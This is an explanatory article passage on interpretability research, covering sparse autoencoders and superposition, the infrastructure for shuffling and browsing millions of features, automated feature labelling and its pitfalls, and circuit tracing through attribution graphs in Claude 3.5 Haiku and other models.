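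Hooks cannot read the attention patterns when a model uses fast attention software such as FlashAttention, which never writes out the full table of proportions. A researcher who wants to see that table has to modify the software or, as with nnterp, switch to a slower version of attention.

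## What had to be built to study millions of learned features?

Hooks let a researcher read any neuron in a running model, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. In 2023, Anthropic researchers described a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to websites) and Korean text. To get less polysemantic units, they trained a second network on billions of saved activations. This approach gave them thousands of features, and later millions, which they had to sort, display and label.

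### More features than neurons

Such mixed neurons may result from superposition. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) describes superposition as a way for a network to represent more features than it has neurons, by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations.

A layer with two numbers can hold three features this way, if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

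a = (1, 0)

b = (−0.5, 0.87)

c = (−0.5, −0.87)

When only a is present, at strength 1, the layer holds (1, 0). A later layer can read each feature by taking the dot product with its direction, which gives 1 for a and −0.5 for b and c. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so only a remains. When a and b are both present, the layer holds (0.5, 0.87), and the dot product for each is 0.5, half its true strength. When all three are present, they cancel out and the layer holds (0, 0).

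Superposition therefore works only if few features are present at once. Text meets this condition fairly well, because a single token rarely relates to Arabic, DNA and San Francisco at the same time. A layer with thousands of numbers also has room for a great many nearly perpendicular directions, so features interfere much less than in this example.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) report in *Towards Monosemanticity* that they tried to prevent polysemantic neurons by training a model in which few neurons are active at a time, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain why using a model with one neuron that is either on or off. The text contains four equally common situations, A to D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron comes on only for A, the model is certain about A but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss, the penalty for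 poor predictions, is ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron comes on for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron with two meanings. The researchers therefore decided to leave the model as it was and separate its features afterwards.

### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder takes a list of activations, x, from one place in a model. Its encoder turns x into a much longer list of feature activations, f, and its decoder turns f back into an approximation of x, written x̂. In the version by Bricken and colleagues,

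f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

where W_e and W_d are weights and b_e and b_d are biases. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature and has a length of 1. Training lowers the average value of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

over the saved activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. The other is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the feature activations, and the number λ sets how heavily it counts.

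In the example with three directions, the feature activations (1, 0, 0) rebuild (1, 0) exactly. So do (2, 1, 1), because a, b and c add up to zero. The penalty is λ for the first and 4λ for the second, so training pushes the autoencoder toward the description with a single active feature. The directions have a fixed length because otherwise the autoencoder could halve the penalty by halving every activation and doubling every direction, without making the activations any sparser.

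Bricken and colleagues chose the autoencoder over stronger algorithms partly because it can handle very large datasets. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features that the model itself cannot access.

The penalty also makes feature activations too small. If x is (1, 0) and only feature a is active, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest when a's activation f is 1 − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, that is 0.9 instead of 1. Barez and colleagues call this the shrinkage effect and describe several designs that reduce or avoid it. A Top-k autoencoder has no such penalty and keeps only the k largest activations, with k commonly between 32 and 150. A JumpReLU autoencoder learns a threshold for each feature, sets activations below it to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. These designs rebuild activations more accurately for the same number of active features, but in a 2025 benchmark,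 such gains didn't reliably lead to better results when people used the features.

### From one layer to a commercial model

Bricken and colleagues tested the method on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors, and focused on a run with 4,096 features.

One of these features responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. The share rises to 98% when the feature is strongly active and falls to 25% when it is barely active. No single neuron matches the feature, and the neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages. The researchers also gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 while holding the feature at its highest observed value. The model then generated text that fitted the feature's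 label.

The researchers had picked this feature because a program can check for Arabic characters. To judge typical features, one of them, Adam Jermyn, scored 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. He gave each a score out of 14, based on how confident he was in an interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the activations and the effect on the logits. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, meaning he couldn't form any hypothesis about a typical neuron. These scores rest on one person's judgement.

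When the researchers replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the model kept 79% of the layer's improvement to its predictions. With an autoencoder of 131,072 features, it kept 94.5%. The researchers caution that the rest may depend on a long tail of rare features, in which case each further percentage point would need more features than the last.

Larger dictionaries (the lists of learned features) also split features that smaller ones keep whole. The 512-feature run had one feature for base64, a way of writing any data as letters and digits, while the 4,096-feature run had three. One responded more to letters, another to digits, and the third seemed to follow no rule. The researchers later found that it responds to base64 strings that decode to ordinary text, a distinction nobody had thought to look for. Bricken and colleagues call this process feature splitting,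 and suggest studying a smaller dictionary for an overview and a larger one for detail.

Seven months later, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three autoencoders on residual stream activations from halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Many features in the larger autoencoders were dead, meaning they weren't active on any of 10 million tokens.

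| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Live features (approx.) | Features for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million | 11 |

The best-known feature responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to images of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. The researchers tested the feature's effect by steering, which means holding a feature at a chosen value while the model runs. When they held it at ten times its highest normal activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This shows that the direction carries the concept, but because the value is far outside the usual range, it is weak evidence of how the model uses the feature in ordinary text.

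An experiment with computer code gives better evidence, because raising and lowering a feature had opposite effects. *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes a feature that is active on misspelled variable names, division by zero and other programming errors, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. When the researchers raised it to three times its maximum activation, the model produced an error message for code that had no bug. When they held it at a large negative value, the model ignored a real bug and gave the result that correct code would produce. With a small change to the prompt, the model rewrote the code without the bug, but this effect depended on the exact prompt.

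*Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that even its largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of London boroughs, although Claude 3 Sonnet could name all of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended mainly on how often it appeared in the training data. As a rough rule, a dictionary with N live features had an even chance of including a concept that occurs about once in N tokens. For a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens, an even chance would require about a billion live features. The model may still represent a concept without its own feature through a combination of other features. For example, "large city that is not a capital" and "in New York state" together identify New York City.

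An autoencoder also needs more training data to learn more features, if it has to see each concept a certain number of times. Researchers studying representation therefore also had to work out how to move all that data.

### Shuffling 100 terabytes

Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) describes two jobs that became too large for the team's code. The more basic one was shuffling the activations used to train autoencoders. Activations from the same text resemble each other, so an autoencoder that receives them in their original order can learn patterns that come only from the order. Shuffling was trivial while the data fit on one GPU, but by the time of *Towards Monosemanticity*, the team had 100 billion lists of activations at about 1 KB each, or 100 TB in total.

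Its first method for large datasets was quick to write. A program drew up a random order for the whole dataset and gave each of many jobs an equal stretch of that order to write out. The items for any one stretch were scattered across the dataset, so every job had to read all of it and keep only its own share. If each job can hold 100 GB, this comes to

100 TB / 100 GB = 1,000 jobs

1,000 × 100 TB = 100 PB of reading

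Shuffling took hours and later days.

The replacement extends a method from a blog post by the trading firm Jane Street. Suppose four people have to shuffle 16 cards, but each can hold only four. Each person takes four cards, shuffles them and deals one onto each of four piles. Each then picks up one pile and shuffles it. The piles are then stacked to form the shuffled deck. Nobody has held more than four cards, and each card has changed hands only twice. The result isn't perfectly random, because every pile gets exactly one card from each person. This hardly matters for training an autoencoder, as long as neighbouring items come from different texts.

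In Anthropic's example, each job reads 100 GB, shuffles it and writes a hundred files of 1 GB. Each pass makes the remaining shuffles a hundred times smaller, so two passes are enough for 10 TB and three for 1 PB. The 100 TB dataset takes three passes, which read 300 TB, less than 1/300 of what the old method would have read. The team reports that it no longer had to think about shuffling after this change.

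Scalable methods for shuffling large datasets already existed, but the team didn't use one at first because it didn't know whether sparse autoencoders would work at all. Many research ideas fail, so the team doesn't invest heavily in infrastructure for an idea until experiments show some success. Strad, a blogger who summarised a discussion among the researchers, describes the same choice between writing code that gives a quick answer and writing code that saves time later. Strad adds that the autoencoders became too large for a single GPU, so engineers had to split their weights across several. Bricken and colleagues had foreseen this problem. An autoencoder with a million features for a layer of 10,000 neurons has about 20 billion weights.

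The rule suited the shuffle because both the quick version and its replacement only reordered the items in a dataset, so the team could swap them without changing the rest of the system. Waiting would cause more trouble if the early shortcut determined how everyone stored their data or wrote their experiments. The rule also applies mainly to software that serves a single idea, whereas Garçon, the company's tool for reading activations, was useful whichever idea succeeded. Anthropic wrote its account to recruit engineers, after an idea had worked, so it doesn't include any project that failed because the team waited too long.

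### A browser for every feature

Training produces each feature as a direction with a number. To find out what a feature responds to, people need to see texts that activate it, so Anthropic built a web page for each feature. The page shows example texts with each token coloured by how strongly the feature activates on it. Producing the data for millions of pages was the team's other large job.

The examples come from a set of 100 million tokens for which the model's activations are already saved. Each job handles one slice of the text for one group of features. For each feature, it keeps the K tokens with the highest activations in its slice, along with ten times as many random tokens on which the feature is active. A second round of jobs then merges the results for each feature. Merging the highest activations is simple. If the top three values are 9, 7, 4 in one slice and 8, 6, 5 in another,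 the overall top three are 9, 8 and 7, and no discarded value could have been among them. The random examples have to be sampled in proportion to how often the feature is active in each slice. If one slice contains 900 activations of a feature and another contains 100, nine tenths of the final sample should come from the first.

The page must also show how the feature responds to the words around each example. At first, the team gave each job a group of features and let it fetch the activations it needed, but the examples were scattered through the dataset, so each job had to read far more than it used. The team fixed this by adding a pass over the text, in which each job read one slice and saved a separate file for each group of features, containing the activations that group would need. The job for each group could then read only that group's files. As with the shuffle, the solution was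 to read the data in the order it was stored and write it in the order the next step needed.

The random examples take ten times as much space as the top ones, but they guard against the known mistake of reading too much into the top examples. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2021) examined the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, a language model from Google. A neuron's top sentences within one dataset often had an obvious theme, but its top sentences in another dataset often had a different, equally convincing one. Each dataset covers only a small part of what the model can represent, so its extreme examples tend to resemble each other for reasons that have little to do with the neuron.

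Taking examples from several datasets helps, as does including weaker activations. Bricken and colleagues point out that many polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning when the viewer sees only their strongest activations. For Jermyn's scoring, they therefore divided each feature's activation range into 11 equal intervals and took examples from all of them. Their features also became less consistent at low activations. The same happened in Claude 3 Sonnet, where the Golden Gate Bridge feature responds weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. Weak activations have less effect on the output, so errors there matter less.

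### Labels written by machine

Nobody can read millions of these pages, so researchers automated the labelling. David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues (2017) had done this for image networks in *Network Dissection*. They collected images in which people had marked the pixels belonging to about 1,200 concepts, such as dogs, grass or striped textures. For each channel, the program found the regions where the activation was in the top 0.5% of its range and compared them with the regions marked for each concept. The score was the area of overlap divided by the total area that the two covered. If a channel's region covers 100 pixels, the dog covers 200 and they share 60, the score is

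60 / (100 + 200 − 60) = 0.25

The channel gets the label of the best-scoring concept on a list, if the score is high enough. This method doesn't require anyone to interpret a picture, but it can find only concepts on the list. Nobody would have listed the boundary between fine and smooth texture before the Circuits team found channels that detect it.

A language model can label neurons without choosing from a fixed list. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Steven Bills, Nick Cammarata and colleagues gave GPT-4 passages of text along with a neuron's activation on each token and asked for a short explanation. They then gave a separate run of GPT-4 only the explanation and some new passages, and asked it to predict the activations. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. An explanation such as "words about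 the weather" scores well only if the neuron is active on those words and inactive elsewhere. The team labelled all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model. Only about 1,000 explanations scored 0.8 or more, and most scored poorly, which could be because the explanations were bad or because the neurons were hard to explain.

The choice of test passages strongly affects this score. Bills and colleagues mixed passages with the strongest activations and random ones. Bricken and colleagues note that a sparse feature is inactive on most random text, so this test mainly measures whether the explanation distinguishes very strong activations from zero. They instead sampled passages from the whole range of activations. They also tried weighting each passage by how common such passages are in real text, but tokens with zero activation then received nearly all the weight, so a prediction of zero everywhere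 could score well.

Bricken and colleagues found a worse fault in the automatic test when they randomly shuffled their transformer's weights and trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model. Its features got a higher median score than the trained model's. Many of them respond to one particular token wherever it occurs, which makes them trivial to explain and predict, but they reflect the text rather than anything the model has learned. Adebayo and colleagues had found the same failure in saliency maps. Human scores favoured the trained model, as did a test in which Claude used a feature's explanation to judge which tokens the feature should make more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time on average for the trained model's features, 58% for its neurons, and no more often than chance (50%) for the shuffled model. A label can therefore pass the prediction test without describing anything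 the model has learned, so checking the feature's effect on the output is a useful safeguard.

Predicting every activation is also expensive. Bricken and colleagues estimated that predicting the activations of 100,000 features on one text of 4,096 tokens would cost between $12,500 and $25,000 at 2023 prices. Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues (2024) proposed cheaper tests in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. In one, the scoring model reads the explanation and several passages and only has to pick out the passages that activate the feature.

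Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Opus to rate how well about 1,000 activating examples fitted a label, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match. Strong activations of the four features they examined got high ratings, and randomly chosen features did much better than randomly chosen neurons. These ratings measure specificity, which is whether the concept is present when the feature is active, but not sensitivity, which is whether the feature is active when the concept is present. If a feature responds only to the Golden Gate Bridge and its label is "famous bridges", every example fits the label, yet the feature misses every other famous bridge. Anyone who wants to use a feature as an alarm needs to know its sensitivity, but Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they had trouble measuring it because it is hard to collect unbiased examples of a concept.

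### Public catalogues

Few laboratories can afford to train such dictionaries, so public catalogues let other researchers start from finished features. OpenAI Microscope, which opened in 2020, did this for image networks. It showed feature visualisations of every important layer and neuron in eight vision models. Each neuron had its own web address, so researchers could discuss the same neuron without running any code.

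Neuronpedia, which Johnny Lin started in 2023, is an open platform that does the same for language model features. It hosts dictionaries from many groups, including Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind released in 2024 for its Gemma 2 models. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, Gemma Scope contains more than 400 sparse autoencoders with more than 30 million features in total, although many of these probably overlap. To train them, the company saved about 20 pebibytes of activations, roughly 200 times the 100 TB that Anthropic had struggled to shuffle.

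Gemma Scope 2 followed in December 2025 for the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion weights. Google DeepMind reports that it stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion weights. The release includes transcoders, which imitate the computation of an MLP instead of rebuilding its activations. Barez and colleagues list the two Gemma catalogues as the main open resources for models with more than 10 billion weights. Llama Scope is a similar collection for the version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. OpenAI researchers also trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4, but outsiders can't run GPT-4 to test what the features do.

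Users of a catalogue are limited to the layers, sparsity and training text that its makers chose, and the labels they see may come from one of the automatic methods above. Most comparisons of autoencoder designs also use Gemma and Llama models, for which dictionaries exist, so it is unclear how far the results apply to other models.

### What goes wrong with the features

Dead features are the easiest fault to detect. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 22 million of them, which used memory and computation during training without describing anything. Bricken and colleagues had reduced the problem by resetting dead features at four points in training. Each time, they took features that had not activated for 12,500 steps and redirected them toward inputs that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. Even so, 168 of the 4,096 features ended up dead, and another 292 were active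 on less than one token in a million.

In a replication published with *Towards Monosemanticity*, Neel Nanda trained an autoencoder on another one-layer model. He found no dead features, but more than half of the features were extremely rare. Almost all of these rare features had the same encoder direction, and on one input 95% of them were active together. Nanda could not work out what the direction meant, but it appeared again when he trained autoencoders from different random starting values, so it seems to belong to the model and not to the autoencoder.

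Duplicate features waste space too. A program can find them by comparing the directions of all pairs of features, and 2025 research showed that pairs with similar directions also tend to be active together. But features with similar directions aren't always redundant. The three base64 features, for example, had different functions.

Feature absorption is harder to notice, and it follows from the sparsity penalty. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and the word "short" along two perpendicular directions. On the word "short", both are present at strength 1, so the activation is (1, 1). If the dictionary has a feature for each direction, the penalty is 2λ. A single feature along the diagonal can reconstruct the same point with an activation of √2 ≈ 1.41, which reduces the penalty to 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a feature for "short" that includes the initial S. The general "starts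 with S" feature then doesn't activate on "short", although it works on most other words.

Chanin and colleagues described this fault in 2025. Barez and colleagues explain that a researcher can detect it by training a linear probe (a simple classifier) on labelled examples of the same concept and looking for inputs where the probe responds and the feature doesn't. If the researcher already knows the concept and has such examples, the probe may detect the concept better than the feature does. Absorption also inflates the specificity ratings, because a feature that misses some cases can still be right whenever it is active.

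A more basic problem is that training twice doesn't give the same dictionary. Bricken and colleagues had found encouraging signs when they trained two transformers that differed only in their random starting values, made a dictionary for each, and matched every feature with the most similar one in the other dictionary. The median correlation between the activations of matched features was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. However, Paulo and Belrose reported in 2026 that autoencoders trained on the same data with different random starting values can learn substantially different features. Barez and colleagues' summary of the evidence is that often fewer than half of the features stay the same. Frequent features with a clear meaning tend to reappear, while rare ones vary. This matters for catalogues because the features a larger dictionary adds are the rare ones. The variation also weakens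 comparisons between autoencoder designs, since two designs may differ less than two runs of the same design.

It may be impossible to eliminate the instability completely. If the directions in a dictionary overlap a lot, several sparse combinations of them can rebuild the same activations, and the training data don't determine which one the model uses. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend treating a dictionary as one valid approximation and reporting how many of its features reappear in other runs. They also describe a 2026 method by Miller and colleagues that makes the combination unique by training the model together with its autoencoder and forcing the features' directions to be at right angles. This changes the model, so the features may not describe the one the researcher set out to study.

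## How is one answer traced through learned features?

A dictionary of features lists what a model can represent, but it doesn't show how the model gets from a question to an answer. In March 2025, Anthropic published two companion papers on tracing single answers through learned features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. It produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others when the model generated one particular token. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's small commercial model.

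### An imitation of the MLPs

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one place in a model. An analyst who wants to know how a feature in layer 3 affects one in layer 10 must also account for the MLPs in between, whose neurons are non-linear and often polysemantic. A transcoder is a small network trained to predict an MLP's output from the same input, using only a few active features at a time. The analyst can replace the MLP with the transcoder and ignore the neurons.

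Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one. For example, the imitation of the third MLP's output is

ŷ₃ = W₁→₃ a₁ + W₂→₃ a₂ + W₃→₃ a₃

where a₁ is the list of feature activations at layer 1, W₁→₃ is the set of weights from those features to the output at layer 3, and so on. Training lowers the squared difference between the imitated and real outputs, added up over all layers, plus a penalty for active features.

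The cross-layer design shortens the graphs because transformers often amplify the same information in one layer after another. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a path of length seven made up of only Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced this path to features in layer 1. But each feature needs its own output weights for every later layer. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training 2 million features for the 2-billion-weight version of Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on an H100 data-centre GPU, and that training 5 million for the 9-billion-weight version would take about 3,800 hours.

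Replacing every MLP with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, a replacement model with 10 million features had the same most probable next token as the original in 50% of cases. The test excluded tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with more than 80% confidence, so easy cases did not raise the score. Haiku's transcoder had 30 million features but a higher average reconstruction error, 21.7% compared with 11.5% for the research model's.

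### From a prompt to a graph

Because the replacement model disagrees with the original half the time, it is a poor guide to any particular answer. The researchers therefore build a corrected version for each prompt, called the local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and, at every layer and token, add an error term to the replacement equal to the MLP's real output minus the transcoder's output. They also fix the attention patterns and the scaling factors of layer normalisation at their values from that run. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but only because the error terms supply whatever the transcoder missed.

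With these parts frozen, the only non-linear step left is each feature's activation threshold. One feature's contribution to another is its activation multiplied by a weight. The program finds this weight with a backward pass, which sums the effects of all the routes between the two features through the residual stream and the attention heads. The expanded weights of the Circuits project also combined routes, but they ignored the ReLUs on those routes and could wrongly show no connection. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already used transcoders to get a strictly linear graph for a given input.

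Suppose a target feature receives input from two others. One has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5, and the other has an activation of 1 and a weight of −0.3. An error term adds 0.4, so the target's total is

2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.3) + 0.4 = 1.1

The two features account for 0.7 of this total of 1.1, and the error term supplies the other 0.4, or 36%. Error terms have no inputs in the graph, so the analyst can't find out where the 0.4 came from. The error term can also determine whether the target feature is active. If the target's threshold is 1, it is active at 1.1 but would have stayed off at 0.7.

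The full graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likely outputs. With around a hundred features active at each token, even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program prunes the graph. It ignores the signs of each node's inputs and converts them into shares. In the example, inputs of 1.0, 0.3 and 0.4 become about 59%, 18% and 24%. Multiplying the shares along a path gives the strength of that path. If A is the table of shares and I is the identity matrix, the combined strength of all paths between each pair of nodes is

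B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where A² covers paths of two steps, A³ covers paths of three, and so on. The program keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then prunes the connections between them. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 of the connections.

Unexplained error accumulates along a path. In one graph from the research model, features and tokens supplied 80% of the input to the important nodes, but only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the figures were 78% and 37%. If error terms supply a fifth of the input at every step, features account for 64% of the influence after two steps and 41% after four, so shorter paths leave much less unexplained.

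### Labels and groups

A person then labels the remaining features, using the texts that activate them, the tokens they promote and the features they connect to. The person also groups features that do the same job on this prompt into a set called a supernode. For example, when the research model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three of the active features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. Their differences don't matter here, because the acronym needs only the initial D. The team tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases it needed. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes a later attempt, which classifies each feature's role by its pattern of responses to a set of test prompts.

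The researchers could check their labels for Haiku's addition features by recording each feature's activation on all 10,000 sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99. They found that they had made many mistakes when labelling the same features from ordinary text. For example, they had labelled one feature as representing any sum ending in 5, when it actually represents adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They could not check features for vaguer subjects, such as harmful requests, as completely.

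### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey and colleagues introduce the method with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then find the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence.

The graph contained evidence of both. On one path, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which activated features that promote the output "Austin". On another, features for the word "capital" activated features that promote the names of capitals in general, which also supported "Austin". The "Dallas" features also connected directly to "Austin".

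The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by changing features in Haiku itself. They held one group of features at a time at a negative multiple of its normal activation. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and Haiku answered with the capitals of other states. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. Inhibiting "say a capital" made Haiku complete the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

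The researchers then replaced the intermediate step, "Texas", with "California". They found the "California" features by making a second graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they inhibited the "Texas" features in the original prompt and activated the "California" features, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Features for places that are not US states sometimes needed stronger activation to change the answer.

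The Sacramento result is the best evidence for the two-step explanation, because that explanation predicts this particular wrong answer. The result does not show how much Haiku normally relies on the path through Texas and how much on the direct path.

Some of the other agreement between the graph and the experiments is automatic. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, so the program calculates the changed MLP outputs in advance, fixes them up to a chosen layer and runs the model normally from there. Suppose a graph shows feature A exciting B, B exciting C, and C promoting a word. Inhibiting A will weaken B almost by construction, so only the effects on C and the word can contradict the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. The choice of settings also favours the graph. Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several layers and used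 the one with the largest effect. They also often had to push features well below zero to change the output, and they suspect this is because their interventions capture the mechanisms incompletely.

In a second case, Haiku followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with one ending in "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues had expected it to select the rhyme only at the last word, but the graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break before the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features there made Haiku write a different line ending in "habit", while the same kind of intervention at other tokens did not change the final word. The researchers also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and Haiku ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time. But they found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they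 examined. Either the transcoder lacked the right features or Haiku does not always select the rhyme in advance.

These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. When a graph works, an experienced analyst can often spot the main mechanism in under ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one or two hours, though testing that understanding can take longer.

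### The open library

On 29 May 2025, Anthropic released software that lets others make such graphs. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed the library, *circuit-tracer*, in Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Decode Research, the group behind Neuronpedia, built the online version. The library computes a graph for a prompt, displays it in a browser, and lets users set feature values and see how the output changes. On Neuronpedia, users can make graphs for their own prompts without installing anything.

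Lindsey and colleagues found the raw graph data of little use on its own and count the interactive interface among their most important contributions. The interface lets a user follow one path at a time and call up a feature's example texts only when needed.

The library needs transcoders already trained for the model. At its release, Anthropic demonstrated it on the smallest Gemma 2 model and on a version of Llama 3.2 with a billion weights. The Gemma graphs used transcoders from the Gemma Scope project. Neuronpedia also presents replications and extensions of circuit tracing by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI.

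### A mechanism with a known answer

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* studies how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already shown in 2023 that certain MLP neurons suppress years before the starting year and promote years after it, so the task is a fair test for a tool that imitates MLPs.

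Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features and reached a token accuracy of 59%, similar to Anthropic's result. Its researchers made a graph for the 1711 prompt and selected the features most strongly connected to the likely answers. They then varied the starting year across about 100 prompts and calculated which answers each feature directly promoted or suppressed.

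The method recovered relevant features without the specially designed experiments used in the 2023 study. Several of the most influential features made the model more likely to output larger numbers, and in ordinary text they were active just before the larger numbers in a sequence. One was also active before a later date in Roman numerals.

The rule that Hanna and colleagues had described was less clear in Goodfire's graph. The neurons they studied adjusted to the starting year, but some of Goodfire's strongest features hardly did. One promoted years above 60 whatever the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 90. Another contributed only when the starting year was 11. One influential feature promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. The graph also included a feature that promoted even years after odd ones. In ordinary text, this feature was active before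 the second of two opposites, as in "pros and cons".

Goodfire suggests that the features may combine to produce the right rule, which its measure would miss because it assesses each feature separately. Choosing the features from a single prompt may also have brought in irrelevant ones, and combining several prompts might give a cleaner circuit. The analysis covered only features at the final token and included no interventions in GPT-2 itself. It therefore shows that the tool can find suitable parts for a known mechanism, but not that GPT-2 uses those parts in the way the graph shows.

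### What the graphs leave out

Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph doesn't explain why the model attends to particular words. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the output but doesn't show that the model attended to it because the word before it was "Aunt". Researchers had explained this mechanism, the induction head, years earlier. On multiple-choice questions, the graph shows the model copying the letter of an option but not how it identified the correct one. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that in many cases this omission makes the graphs "essentially useless".

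An attention score depends on a query and a key, so an analyst can divide it among pairs of features, one from each position. In the example, an important pair would be a feature for "this word is Aunt" and one for "the previous word was Aunt". This is difficult because a hundred active features at each position give 10,000 pairs for one head and one pair of positions. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) presented a method that explains attention patterns through such interactions and adds them to attribution graphs. The problem remains open. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (ICML 2026) still describes a lack of tools for explaining why a model attends to a particular token, and proposes another way to split the scores into interpretable parts.

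The error terms can also hide the whole mechanism. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a malware request written in scrambled capitals, it refused, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so they could not trace what had triggered the refusal. They say they found interesting mechanisms in other cases despite the errors, and they present those findings as partial descriptions. Using more features reduces the error, though with diminishing returns.

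The graphs also leave out inactive features, though what matters may be that something kept a feature off. In Haiku, for example, features for well-known people suppress features for being unable to answer a question. To find these features, the researchers paired prompts about known names, such as Michael Jordan, with prompts about unknown ones, such as "Michael Batkin", and focused on features that were active in at least one prompt of each pair.

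A graph also explains only one answer to one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, so graphs of the same behaviour may have few features in common. The weights between features don't depend on the prompt, so they could in principle provide a general diagram. But many large weights have no effect because they connect features that are never active together. The researchers got a readable diagram for addition by keeping only features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums. They have had less success with broader subjects.

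The most basic objection is that the transcoder may reach the same outputs as the original model by a different route. In the Copenhagen example, the graph made with separate transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers. The shorter cross-layer graph can't show this, so it is wrong about the mechanism if the original model works that way. Ameisen and colleagues reply that they trained on varied text and made the transcoder match every layer's output as well as the final answer. They concede that this doesn't guarantee the same mechanism, and rely on testing the graphs afterwards.

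Their broader tests gave mixed results. On 20 prompts, they removed each feature in turn and compared the effects on later features with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, although some of this agreement was automatic for the reason described above. They also made the same changes in the original model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the two models diverged further with each additional layer. Larger dictionaries, which leave less unexplained error, were if anything slightly less faithful on this test. Lindsey and colleagues called the method a stepping stone and expected something other than cross-layer transcoders to replace it. In 2026, Barez and colleagues still listed the fidelity of such proxies as an open problem.

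## Did the tools help people repair, predict or audit models?

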